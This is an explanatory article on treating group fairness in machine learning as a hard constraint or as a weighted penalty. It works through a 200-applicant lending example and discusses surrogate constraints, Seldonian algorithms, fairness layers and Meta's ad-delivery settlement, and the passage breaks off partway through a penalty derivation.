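# Fairness as a Hard Constraint or a Weighted Objective in Machine Learning

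## Group fairness criteria and the training problem they change

Lenders, employers and courts base decisions on machine learning predictions of how a person's case will turn out. A system that predicts well overall can still treat groups very differently. It may turn down more applicants from one group than from another, or its mistakes may mostly harm one group. Researchers have proposed dozens of group fairness criteria, which are statistical conditions that compare how a system treats two or more groups.

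A designer who has chosen a fairness criterion can add it to the model's training problem as a hard constraint or as a weighted penalty. A hard constraint sets a limit and excludes any solution that violates it, however well that solution performs otherwise. With a penalty, the designer measures the gap between the groups, multiplies it by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from the system's performance, so a large enough gain in performance can outweigh a larger gap.

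### What a model minimises

A lender trains a model on records of past loans. Each record holds features of the borrower, such as income and payment history, and an outcome Y, equal to 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The model is a formula with adjustable settings that turns the features into a prediction. A loss function assigns each prediction a number, small when the prediction was close to the outcome and large when it was far off, and the lender looks for the settings with the lowest average loss on the past loans. The textbook chapter *Classification* uses the word risk for the expected loss over a whole population. The lender is trying to minimise risk but has only a sample to work from.

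Cross-entropy is a common loss for yes-or-no outcomes. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use it in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* for tasks such as classifying credit risk. If a model predicts that a borrower will repay with probability q, the loss is −ln q if the borrower repays and −ln(1 − q) if the borrower defaults. Suppose 30 past borrowers have identical features and 18 of them repaid. Predicting 0.8 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.78, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.67, the lowest possible. Minimising the loss therefore moves predictions towards the true repayment rate among people who look alike in the data.

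The sum contains no term that compares how groups fare. Removing group membership from the features does not add one. It may not even hide the group, since other features often encode it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

Training produces a score, here an estimate of the chance of repayment, which the lender must turn into a decision. The lender usually does this with a threshold, approving everyone who scores above it and denying the rest. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the right threshold from the costs and benefits of each outcome. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1, a loan with repayment chance p has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, as *Classification*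 assumes in an illustration with US credit scores, the threshold rises to 6/7, about 0.86.

### Two hundred loan applicants

Groups A and B have 100 loan applicants each. An accurate score sorts them into three bands, with repayment chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A repaid loan is worth +1 to the lender, a default −1 and a denial 0.

| Repayment chance | Value of a loan | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
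|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 20 | 50 |
| Would repay, of 100 | | 69 | 51 |

The last row gives the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. For A it is 0.9 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, and the same sum for B is 51.

With no fairness rule, the lender approves the top two bands in both groups, which is 80 people in A and 50 in B. The expected value is 46 from A and 22 from B, or 68 in total. A rule's value is the number of approved people who repay minus the number who default. Since 120 of the 200 applicants would repay, the number of wrong decisions always equals 120 minus the value. The rule with the highest value is therefore also the most accurate, with 52 mistakes in 200 decisions, or 74% accuracy. In this example, "performance" can mean either value or accuracy.

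A rule may also approve only part of a band, such as half its members chosen by lot. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) defines decision rules in this general way, as a probability of approval for each person. Six such probabilities, one for each band in each group, describe any rule the lender could build from score and group alone.

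Decision and outcome together give four kinds of case, which statisticians lay out in a confusion matrix. Approved people who repay are true positives, and approved people who default are false positives. Denied people who would have repaid are false negatives, and denied people who would have defaulted are true negatives. Under the lender's rule the counts are:

| | A, repays | A, defaults | B, repays | B, defaults |
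|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 63 | 17 | 36 | 14 |
| Denied | 6 | 14 | 15 | 35 |

### Five criteria

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves, G is the group, S is the score, and P(x ∣ y) is the share of cases with y that also have x.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 ∣ G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ G = B)

Demographic parity ignores repayment, and Hardt and colleagues repeat two older objections that follow from this. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, a lender who predicted repayment perfectly would violate it whenever base rates differ. Such a lender would approve 69 people in A and 51 in B, a gap of 18 percentage points. *Classification* reports the argument in favour of demographic parity,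 which is that all groups have an equal claim to the good that the lender hands out.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed comparing only people who share an outcome. Equal opportunity holds when, among people with the good outcome, the lender approves each group at the same rate:

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = B)

Each side of the equation is a true positive rate. Equalized odds also requires the matching equation for Y = 0, so false positive rates must be equal too. The perfect lender satisfies both criteria.

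Calibration within groups concerns the score, before any threshold. Among people with score s, a fraction s has the outcome, in every group:

P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

Predictive parity returns to the decision and looks at how approvals turn out. Among approved people, the same share in each group has the good outcome:

P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = B)

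The lender's rule gives these figures (the gaps come from unrounded rates):

| Quantity | Criterion that equalises it | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Demographic parity | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity, equalized odds | 91.3% | 70.6% | 20.7 |
| False positive rate | Equalized odds | 54.8% | 28.6% | 26.3 |
| Share of approved who repay | Predictive parity | 78.75% | 72% | 6.75 |
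| Repayment rate at score 0.6 | Calibration within groups | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The lender applied the same threshold to everyone, but the first four rows still show a gap because the two groups are spread differently across the bands. Of B's 51 repayers, 15 are in the bottom band, compared with 6 of A's 69, and the lender denies everyone in that band. Corbett-Davies and Goel see this as a reason to distrust any criterion based on the confusion matrix. When risk is distributed differently across groups, an accurate score with one threshold will generally produce unequal error rates, and equalizing them means treating equally risky people differently. *Classification* replies that error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that measuring them gives a lender a reason to collect better data. Both points hold for the 200 applicants. Two people with a score of 0.6 get the same decision whatever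 their group, but a person in B who would repay is more than three times as likely to be denied as one in A.

The score is calibrated by construction but fails predictive parity, a similar criterion. In A, 50 of the 80 approved people come from the top band, compared with 20 of the 50 in B, so B's approved borrowers repay less often. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict reoffending, makes the general point that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold.

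The cross-entropy sum explains why ordinary training tends to produce calibration without any fairness rule. In *Classification*, a random forest, a standard type of model, was trained to predict income from US census data for three states, and its scores were close to calibrated in each of the three largest racial groups. This depends on the model being able to infer group membership from the features. Where it can, requiring calibration may change the training problem very little, and criteria on approval rates and error rates change it most.

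Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are easier to write into an optimisation because they sort people by group and actual outcome, which the model does not change. Predictive parity and calibration sort people by the model's own output, so every change to the model also changes who is being compared. For this reason, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a training method for criteria of the first kind but excludes predictive parity and calibration. A designer also cannot require all the main criteria at once, because they conflict when base rates differ between groups, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows again.

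Papers differ on which outcome counts as "positive", and the choice can reverse a finding. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* uses the bad outcome, reoffending, as the positive, and Corbett-Davies and Goel code the denial of a loan as 1. With that labelling, a false positive is an applicant who would repay but whom the lender turns down. The false positive rates among the 200 applicants are then 8.7% for A and 29.4% for B, whereas A has the higher rate in the table above.

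### Measuring the gap

The gap is the difference between groups on the chosen criterion, in percentage points. Under the lender's rule, the demographic parity gap is 30 points. Equalized odds has two gaps, so a designer has to limit both or track the larger one.

Some authors use a ratio instead. B's approval rate is 62.5% of A's, which would fall short of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Others compare each group with the whole population. The lender approves 65% of all applicants, so A and B are each only 15 points from parity. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness tools, describes a method in the toolkit AIF360 that lets the user set a "difference bound", and notes that two groups may differ by up to twice that bound. A lender who entered 0.15, believing it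 capped the difference between A and B at 15 points, could get the original rule back unchanged.

### The two forms side by side

V(d) is the performance of a decision rule d, and gap(d) is its gap on the chosen criterion. The table shows both forms and applies them to the lender's original rule and to a rule that approves everybody. Approving everybody closes the demographic parity gap and earns 40.

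| | Hard constraint | Weighted term |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | maximise V(d) subject to gap(d) ≤ δ | maximise V(d) − w × gap(d) |
| Number the designer picks | tolerance δ, the largest gap allowed, in points | weight w, in units of value per point |
| Original rule: value 68, gap 30 | inadmissible if δ = 10 | 68 − 15 = 53 if w = 0.5 |
| Approve everybody: value 40, gap 0 | admissible, with value 40 | 40 |

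With a tolerance of 10 points the original rule is out, and it would still be out if it earned ten times as much. At a weight of 0.5 it stays in the running and beats approving everybody. (Neither rule is the best available under either form.)

The research literature mostly writes the same two problems as minimisations. Yang and colleagues minimise risk subject to a gap of at most δ. Agarwal and colleagues minimise the error rate subject to a list of inequalities, with one pair per group for demographic parity. They loosen each inequality slightly because rates measured on a sample are never exact. In the weighted version, *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) adds λ times a fairness penalty to the prediction loss. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) instead subtracts λ times a fairness measure from the risk, because its measure rises as the classifier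 gets fairer.

### Form and stage

A designer must separately choose when to intervene. They can change the data before training (pre-processing), change the optimization problem solved in training (in-processing), or change a trained model's decisions without retraining it, for example by using group-specific thresholds (post-processing).

Surveys usually sort methods by stage, which often obscures whether a method uses a constraint or a penalty. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) groups "constraints or penalty terms" under in-processing as if they were one technique. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) describes in-processing methods as integrating fairness constraints into training, but its own in-processing method is a penalty. A reader could easily conclude from such descriptions that weights belong to training and that any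 method applied after training must be a constraint.

Post-processing can treat fairness as a constraint or as a weighted objective. Hardt and colleagues treat it as a constraint. They adjust a finished predictor's decisions to minimise expected loss while satisfying equalized odds exactly. With two groups and a yes-or-no predictor, this means finding only four numbers, the probability of approval for each combination of group and original prediction. Ţifrea and colleagues use a weight. They freeze the trained model and train only a correction added to its output. The correction is trained to minimise the distance between the new and old predictions plus λ times the fairness penalty. For generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, they prove that for every value of λ this objective equals the in-training objective plus a constant, so the two have the same solution.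 The proof does not apply to larger models such as neural networks, but for these the two versions reached similar combinations of error and fairness in experiments on several standard datasets.

Eberhard and colleagues reached much the same result with a different method. Their second step uses the first model's predictions in place of the true outcomes, so whoever makes the adjustment does not need the original training labels. In ordinary linear regression with no redundant features and a convex fairness penalty (one where any local minimum is also a global minimum), the two-step model is identical to the jointly trained one.

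The same constraint can also be applied at different stages. Yang and colleagues start from a single constrained problem and give one algorithm that solves it during training and another that solves it afterwards. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017) intervenes before training. It treats the transformation of the data as an optimisation with three goals: controlling discrimination, limiting the distortion of individual records and keeping the data useful. A designer therefore has to decide at this stage too which goals to set as fixed limits and which to trade off.

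The stage at which an organization can intervene for fairness often depends on its access to the model. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor cannot retrain the model and has to work with the output, but it can still choose between setting a hard limit on the gap between groups and adding a weighted penalty for that gap to its objective.

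## Fairness as a hard constraint

Under a hard constraint, the designer looks for the best-performing decision rule among those that meet every limit, which are called the feasible set. A smaller tolerance δ shrinks this set, so the performance of the best remaining rule can only stay the same or get worse.

### The lender's best feasible rules

Call the six approval probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for A's top, middle and bottom bands, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ for B's. The numbers approved are also percentages:

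approved in A = 50p₁ + 30p₂ + 20p₃

approved in B = 20q₁ + 30q₂ + 50q₃

value = 40p₁ + 6p₂ − 8p₃ + 16q₁ + 6q₂ − 20q₃

Under demographic parity, neither count may exceed the other by more than δ. Every expression here is linear, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly. At least one rule is always feasible, because approving nobody gives a gap of zero. (A designer who requires several criteria at once can lose that assurance.)

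With δ = 0, the lender must approve the same number of people in both groups. Each of the first 50 approvals in either group has a positive expected value. After that, the next person in A adds 0.2 and the next person in B subtracts 0.4, so each further pair lowers the total by 0.2. The best rule therefore approves 50 people in each group, for a total expected value of 40 + 22 = 62. With δ = 10, the lender can also approve ten people from A's middle band, chosen by lot.

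| Tolerance | Approved in A | Approved in B | Value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80 | 50 | 68 | 74% |
| 10 points | 60 | 50 | 64 | 72% |
| 0 points | 50 | 50 | 62 | 71% |

B's approvals are the same in every row, so the lender meets the limit only by levelling down, turning away people in A while nobody in B gains.

A designer can also set a minimum ratio of approval rates, which *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) writes as 1 − ε. Setting ε = 0.2 gives the four-fifths rule. With 50 approvals in B, the lender could then approve an average of 62.5 people in A, for a value of 64.5. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) allows separate lower and upper bounds for each group.

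Designers rarely require a fairness gap of exactly zero. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, give three reasons: a zero gap may be achievable only by trivial models, it may greatly reduce accuracy, and achieving it on the training data does not guarantee it on new data.

### Four meanings of "hard"

A lender who reports a hard limit of 10 points could mean any of four things.

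| Where the limit holds | What the lender knows | Methods that deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| In the written problem | The designer asked for a gap of at most 10 points, but the trained model may have a larger one | Constraints on a smooth stand-in for the gap |
| On the training sample | The gap among past applicants is at most 10 points, or very close to it | The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues; the adjusted decisions of Hardt and colleagues |
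| On new data, with a stated probability | The chance that training returned a model with a larger gap in the population is at most, say, 5% | Seldonian algorithms, which test a model on held-out data before releasing it |
| In every batch of outputs | Each time the model runs, the quantity under control is within the limit | Fairness layers, which correct a neural network's outputs |

These four do not get progressively stricter. A fairness layer can keep average scores equal in every batch and still leave a large gap in approvals, as the lending example will show.

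### Smooth stand-ins for the gap

The six probabilities made the lender's problem easy. A real model has settings that affect everyone at once, and most training algorithms adjust them in small steps. At each step the algorithm calculates how a slight change in each setting would change the loss.

That calculation does not help with a gap in yes-or-no decisions. A slight change in the settings usually moves nobody across the approval threshold, so the gap stays the same and its slope is zero. When somebody does cross, the gap jumps. Zafar, Valera and colleagues ran into this problem with the four-fifths rule in *Fairness Constraints* (2017). They also point out that the rule is not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum.

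Their way out was to constrain a surrogate, a smoother quantity that stands in for the gap. A linear classifier draws a boundary through the data and approves everyone on one side of it. Zafar and his co-authors measure each person's signed distance d(xᵢ) from that boundary, which is positive for approvals and negative for denials. They then limit the covariance between distance and group membership:

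−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

Here N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and z̄ is the average of z. For linear classifiers such as logistic regression, the constraint is convex and makes training only slightly harder. The model also does not need group membership to make decisions.

Lowering the threshold c generally brings approval rates closer together, but c does not directly set the maximum gap in percentage points. A designer who wants a gap of at most 10 points has to try several values of c and measure the resulting gap.

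Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem. They minimise the covariance while requiring the loss to stay within a chosen percentage of its unconstrained minimum, which makes accuracy the hard constraint. They designed this version for the "business necessity" clause in US discrimination law, which lets an employer justify some disparity if performance requires it. A lender who minimised the gap while requiring a value of at least 64 would reach the same 60 and 50 approvals as one who set a tolerance of 10 points.

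### How a satisfied surrogate can leave the gap open

Bendekgey and Sudderth note that, with two groups, the covariance is proportional to the difference between the groups' average distances. Setting the covariance to zero makes those averages equal but does not ensure equal approval rates.

In the lending example, a model can satisfy the covariance constraint without narrowing the approval gap. Each applicant's distance is the score minus one half, which gives 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 for the three bands. The average distance is 0.19 in A and 0.01 in B, and the covariance is a quarter of the difference, 0.045. Suppose a model raises the distance of B's 20 strongest applicants from 0.4 to 1.3. B's average rises to 0.19 and the covariance falls to zero, which satisfies even the strictest possible constraint. But the lender was already approving those 20 people, so no decision changes and the approval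 gap is still 30 points.

The covariance can also stay the same while the real gap changes. Adding 0.3 to everybody's distance leaves the covariance at 0.045, because both averages rise equally. But all 200 applicants are now on the approval side, so the gap is zero.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that every linear constraint of this type has the same blind spot. If a model has an intercept, a constant added to all scores, changing it does not affect whether the constraint is met. They also found that the problem gets worse as models become more flexible. Using 1,000 training examples from Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict income, they varied the fairness limit and the model's complexity. For complex models, tightening the limit had no effect on the real gap. A flexible model can meet the limit by changing the scores of a few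 people, much as the lender's model did with B's top band.

They then compared methods on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times and setting the limit at zero. On Adult and a Dutch dataset, two linear surrogates, including the covariance constraint, gave reasonable results with a simple model but failed with a more flexible one. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the surrogates made little or no difference with either model.

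Other surrogates have their own problems. One earlier method used two curves, one above the real gap and one below it, with a proof that limiting both would limit the gap. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that with equal limits in both directions, no model could meet the constraints unless the tolerance was above 113 percentage points, although a real gap cannot exceed 100. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) tested existing surrogates on similar data and also found that they followed the real gap poorly. The surrogate it proposed instead, based on the hyperbolic tangent, tracked the gap more closely because it flattens out for people far above the threshold.

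Lohaus and his co-authors proposed a different remedy, SearchFair, which uses a surrogate to generate models but measures the real gap to choose among them. It adds the surrogate to the objective with a weight, then looks for one weight at which the model favours the first group and another at which it favours the second. Under mild conditions the gap changes continuously as the weight moves from one value to the other, so it must pass through zero. SearchFair searches for that point by repeatedly halving the interval between the weights. In the experiments its gap was always close to zero. On the Adult dataset, however, every method that achieved demographic parity did so with a model that gave nearly everyone the same answer.

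Bendekgey and Sudderth later showed that the two starting weights may not exist. The linear surrogate has no lower bound, so past a certain weight an algorithm can keep improving its objective by pushing a single setting towards infinity, which makes its predictions worse. In one artificial example, a model trained with the linear surrogate had a gap of 3 points and 74% accuracy. Adding one extreme data point, which an unconstrained model already classified correctly, cut the accuracy to 53%. They expect the problem to be more common in deep networks, which can learn a feature that lowers the surrogate but barely reduces the real gap.

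So a statement that a model "satisfies a fairness constraint" means little until someone has measured the gap in its actual decisions.

### Limits on training weights

A designer can also constrain the data a model learns from. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) does this for boosting, which combines many simple models. In each round, a new model trains on the same examples, with extra weight on those the combined model still gets wrong. Before training each new model, the paper's algorithm, FairProj, moves these weights to the nearest set that meets a fairness limit. For equal opportunity, the total weight on people with the good outcome may differ between groups by no more than ε.

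The weights meet this limit in every round, but Asiaee and Aryan state explicitly that the finished classifier has no limit. They averaged results over ten random splits of three datasets, including German Credit, which concerns loans, and COMPAS, which concerns reoffending. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the equal opportunity gap in points.

| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
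| Ordinary boosting | 85.4%, 18.5 | 74.5%, 9.7 | 66.9%, 18.8 |
| FairProj, ε = 0.25 | 81.1%, 4.3 | 73.3%, 4.6 | 66.9%, 18.8 |
| FairProj, ε = 0.10 | 80.4%, 2.9 | 73.5%, 6.3 | 66.0%, 16.9 |
| Reductions method, tolerance 0.05 | 76.1%, 0.0 | 70.0%, 0.0 | 58.6%, 5.0 |

On Adult, the gap shrank greatly. On COMPAS, the ordinary weights already met the looser limit, so FairProj left them unchanged and the gap stayed at 18.8 points. On German Credit, the gap was slightly larger under the tighter limit, but the difference is well within the variation between splits.

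The reductions method constrains the predictions directly and reached much smaller fairness gaps. But on two datasets, its accuracy and gap were the same across all ten splits, as one would expect if the model made the same prediction for everyone. Such a model always satisfies equal opportunity, so meeting the constraint doesn't show that a model is useful.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, Amsterdam's system for flagging welfare applications for investigation. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city reduced the difference by reweighting the training data. When the city tried the model on live applications, the rates of wrongful flags were unequal again, and it dropped the project. The case shows that a correction which works in development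 can fail on new applicants. It is poor evidence against hard constraints, though, because reweighting never limited the model's decisions.

### Testing a model before releasing it

Even a limit on the real gap may not hold for new people, because a sample only approximates the population. If a model approves 60 of 100 sampled applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, the measured gap is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is about 7. Optimisation increases the risk because a looser limit allows better performance. The algorithm therefore tends to pick a model whose measured gap is right at the limit, and around half of such models will exceed the limit in the population.

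*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) uses linear regression to show why a user cannot simply exclude unfair models in advance. In its artificial example, an employer predicts aptitude from the quality of a résumé, which equals true aptitude plus random noise. Average aptitude is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The most accurate line multiplies résumé quality by two thirds, so it underestimates the first group by a third of a point on average and overestimates the second by the same amount. This gap arises even though the groups are equally large, the data are unbiased and group membership is not an input to the model. More data would not remove it, because the most accurate line has this gap. A user would have to analyse the population to discover it.

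Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, move that work to whoever designs the algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies a condition of this form:

Pr(gap(a(D)) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − α

D is the training data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, and α is the largest acceptable chance of failure. The gap here is the one in the population. The user chooses the fairness criterion, δ and α. The algorithm then works as follows:

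1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. In candidate selection, it uses the first part to find one model that should perform well and also pass the coming test.
3. In the safety test, it uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's gap, at a confidence level of 1 − α.
4. If the bound is within the tolerance, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

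Say the lender allows A's approval rate to exceed B's by at most 10 points, with α = 5%. The candidate approves 55% of A and 50% of B in the held-out data, a measured gap of 5 points. Whether the candidate passes depends on the number of held-out applicants and the statistical method.

| Held-out applicants per group | Upper bound, normal approximation | Upper bound, Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
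| 100 | 16.6 points | 22.3 points |
| 1,000 | 8.7 points | 10.5 points |
| 10,000 | 6.2 points | 6.7 points |

With 100 applicants per group, the algorithm rejects the model under both Hoeffding's inequality and the normal approximation. With 1,000, whether it accepts the model depends on which method it uses. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, whatever its distribution. The normal approximation gives a tighter bound but is not exact. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

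The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023), which applies the same design to the internal features a model learns, proves that the guarantee holds however the algorithm picks its candidate. A poor choice only makes the candidate more likely to fail the test. One common cause of failure is that candidate selection checks thousands of models against the same data and picks one that looks fair by luck. To compensate, the method doubles the width of the confidence interval during selection. A successor, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), also recommends widening it. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proves, for a related algorithm and under stated assumptions, that the chance of getting a solution approaches one as the sample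 grows.

Thomas and his co-authors tested their Seldonian algorithms on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The first task was to predict grade averages over three semesters from scores on nine entrance exams. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of roughly 95%.

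The second task was to predict whether a student's average would be above 3.0, under five fairness criteria including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The researchers ran 250 trials and set α at 5%. They compared their Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms with Fairlearn, which implements the reductions approach, and with the covariance constraint of Zafar and his co-authors. Both of the existing methods always returned a model, but each broke the limit under at least one criterion. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. They returned "no solution found" when data were scarce, but with a reasonable amount of data they produced models without a significant loss of accuracy.

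A third experiment, which adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, compared a Seldonian constraint with a penalty. An ordinary algorithm was penalized for low blood sugar but still often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment after one to five months of data.

For the patient, "no solution found" means staying on the existing treatment, which is a sensible fallback. For a lender, keeping the existing rule may be a bad fallback. The model that failed with 100 applicants per group had a measured gap of 5 points, while the existing rule has a gap of 30. The lender needs to decide in advance what happens after a failed test. The guarantee also assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the data, so a change in who applies can invalidate it.

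### Building the limit into a neural network

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, enforce the limit each time the network runs. They add a "fairness layer" after its last layer. The network produces raw scores z for a batch of people, and the fairness layer replaces them with the closest scores p that meet the constraint:

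minimise Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)² subject to |average p in A − average p in B| ≤ ε

The layer is also present during training, so the network learns to make predictions that are still good after the correction. Standard training works with the layer because its output changes smoothly with its input almost everywhere. Where the constraint is binding, the layer removes any part of a training step that would push against the constraint and keeps the rest.

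The constraint applies to average scores, which again stand in for decisions. The lender's raw scores average 0.69 in A and 0.51 in B. If ε = 0, the layer subtracts 0.09 from every score in A and adds 0.09 to every score in B, which makes the averages equal. The middle band in A now has a score of 0.51 and the bottom band in B has 0.39, so with a threshold of one half every decision is the same as before and the approval gap is still 30 points. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They use averages because counting yes-or-no decisions would make the problem non-convex. When the designer cares about the score itself, as with a predicted wage, the guarantee applies directly.

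Satisfying the constraint in every batch also doesn't guarantee satisfying it overall. Suppose 90 people from A and 10 from B apply in the morning, and everyone scores 0.8. In the afternoon 10 from A and 90 from B apply, and everyone scores 0.4. Each batch has a gap of zero, but over the day A averages 0.76 and B averages 0.44. Keeping the mix of groups constant across batches solves this, when the operator can arrange it. For small batches, the researchers switch to a penalty whose weight rises after a violation and falls when the gap is below ε. They prove that the long-run average gap across batches is at most ε, though any single batch may exceed it.

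They compared the layer with correcting an ordinary network's outputs after training, and with training under a penalty large enough to meet the constraint. The image results below are for one of five network designs.

| Task | Fairness layer | Correction after training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person smiling? (CelebA, accuracy) | 91.8% | 88.8% | 50.1% |
| Is the person over 30? (FairFace, accuracy) | 80.8% | 76.5% | 55.1% |
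| Hourly wage of 1,200 employees (squared error) | 0.0834 | 0.0838 | 0.0933 |

The layer beat the later correction for all five designs, usually by 2 to 5%. The image comparison put the penalty at a disadvantage because the tolerances were tiny, at 0.001 and 0.0001, and the researchers chose weights that would meet them. The resulting networks did little better than guessing, which is little evidence of how a penalty would perform at a looser tolerance. The wage task is more informative. A penalty with a weight of 100 met all ten constraints but had a larger error. With a weight of 10 it met nine, and with a weight of 1 it met only one.

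A test on 2,102 small-business loan applications limited how much average scores could differ between rural and other businesses, and between new and established ones. All three methods met the limits in each of 25 random splits of the data. The layer ranked applicants about 1.5% better than the later correction, by a standard measure, while the heavily penalised network predicted the same outcome for everyone.

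The researchers also generated 32 artificial datasets, this time choosing each penalty weight on separate validation data. The penalty still often failed to keep the gap within the limit on the test data. In one setting it failed 11 times, and in seven of those the gap was about seven times the tolerance or more. The fairness layer had the lowest error on 22 to 27 of the datasets, depending on batch size. It did worse on six to eight datasets where predictions also had to stay within a narrow range, possibly because training gets stuck when the range is so small.

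### A limit under court supervision

Meta has had to meet a fairness constraint on a deployed system. The US Justice Department alleged that the people to whom Meta's algorithms showed housing advertisements differed in sex and estimated race or ethnicity from the audience advertisers had made eligible to see them. Under a settlement in June 2022, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one.

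The two sides announced numerical targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the difference between the two audiences had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The 10% limit is therefore strict for most ads, but about one in 12 may exceed it by any amount for sex, and nearly one in five may do so for race or ethnicity.

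The targets apply to what the system does in operation, so Meta could not meet them by adding a constraint to a training problem. It had to send regular reports to the government and to an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, which published its first verification report in June 2023. The Justice Department explained that the court had final authority to resolve disputes over what information Meta must hand over. In a letter to the judge, the U.S. government set June 27, 2026, as the agreement's end date.

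In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), independent researchers Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system as advertisers by running real ads. They found that it reduced the differences between audiences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement's targets are based on how often Meta shows an ad, not how many individuals see it, so Meta could meet them without giving more people access to housing ads.

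## Fairness as a weighted term in the objective

The weight is the most performance the designer is willing to give up to narrow the gap by one point. With a weight of 0.5, the lender would give up at most half the profit on one repaid loan to bring the two approval rates one point closer.

The weight means little without its units. If the lender writes the gap as a fraction, 0.30 instead of 30 points, keeping the same exchange rate requires a weight of 50. If ten times as many people apply, in the same proportions, every value grows tenfold, and the weight must grow tenfold too. A weight that worked well on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another.

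### The jump at 0.2

The lender narrows the gap most cheaply by turning away people in A's middle band, at a cost of 0.2 per point. The best value attainable with a gap of g points is therefore 62 + 0.2g, for any g from 0 to 30. These best values make up the accuracy-fairness frontier, which for this lender is a straight line. Subtracting a penalty of w per point leaves

62 + (0.2 − w)g

| Best rule with a gap of | Value | Net of penalty, w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.3 |
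|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 68 | 65 | 62 | 59 |
| 10 points | 64 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| 0 points | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Any weight below 0.2 leaves the gap at 30 points, and any weight above it closes the gap entirely. At exactly 0.2, every gap from 0 to 30 points gives the same objective value. A 10-point gap is therefore never the only optimum, so a lender who wants that compromise cannot select it by adjusting the weight, although a hard constraint with a tolerance of 10 points produces it. Small changes near the threshold can also have large effects. If the weight moves from 0.19 to 0.21, 30 people in A lose their loans.

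### The shape of the penalty

The lender can get the 10-point gap by squaring it. With a weight of 0.01 on the squared gap, the objective becomes

62 + 0.2g − 0.01g²

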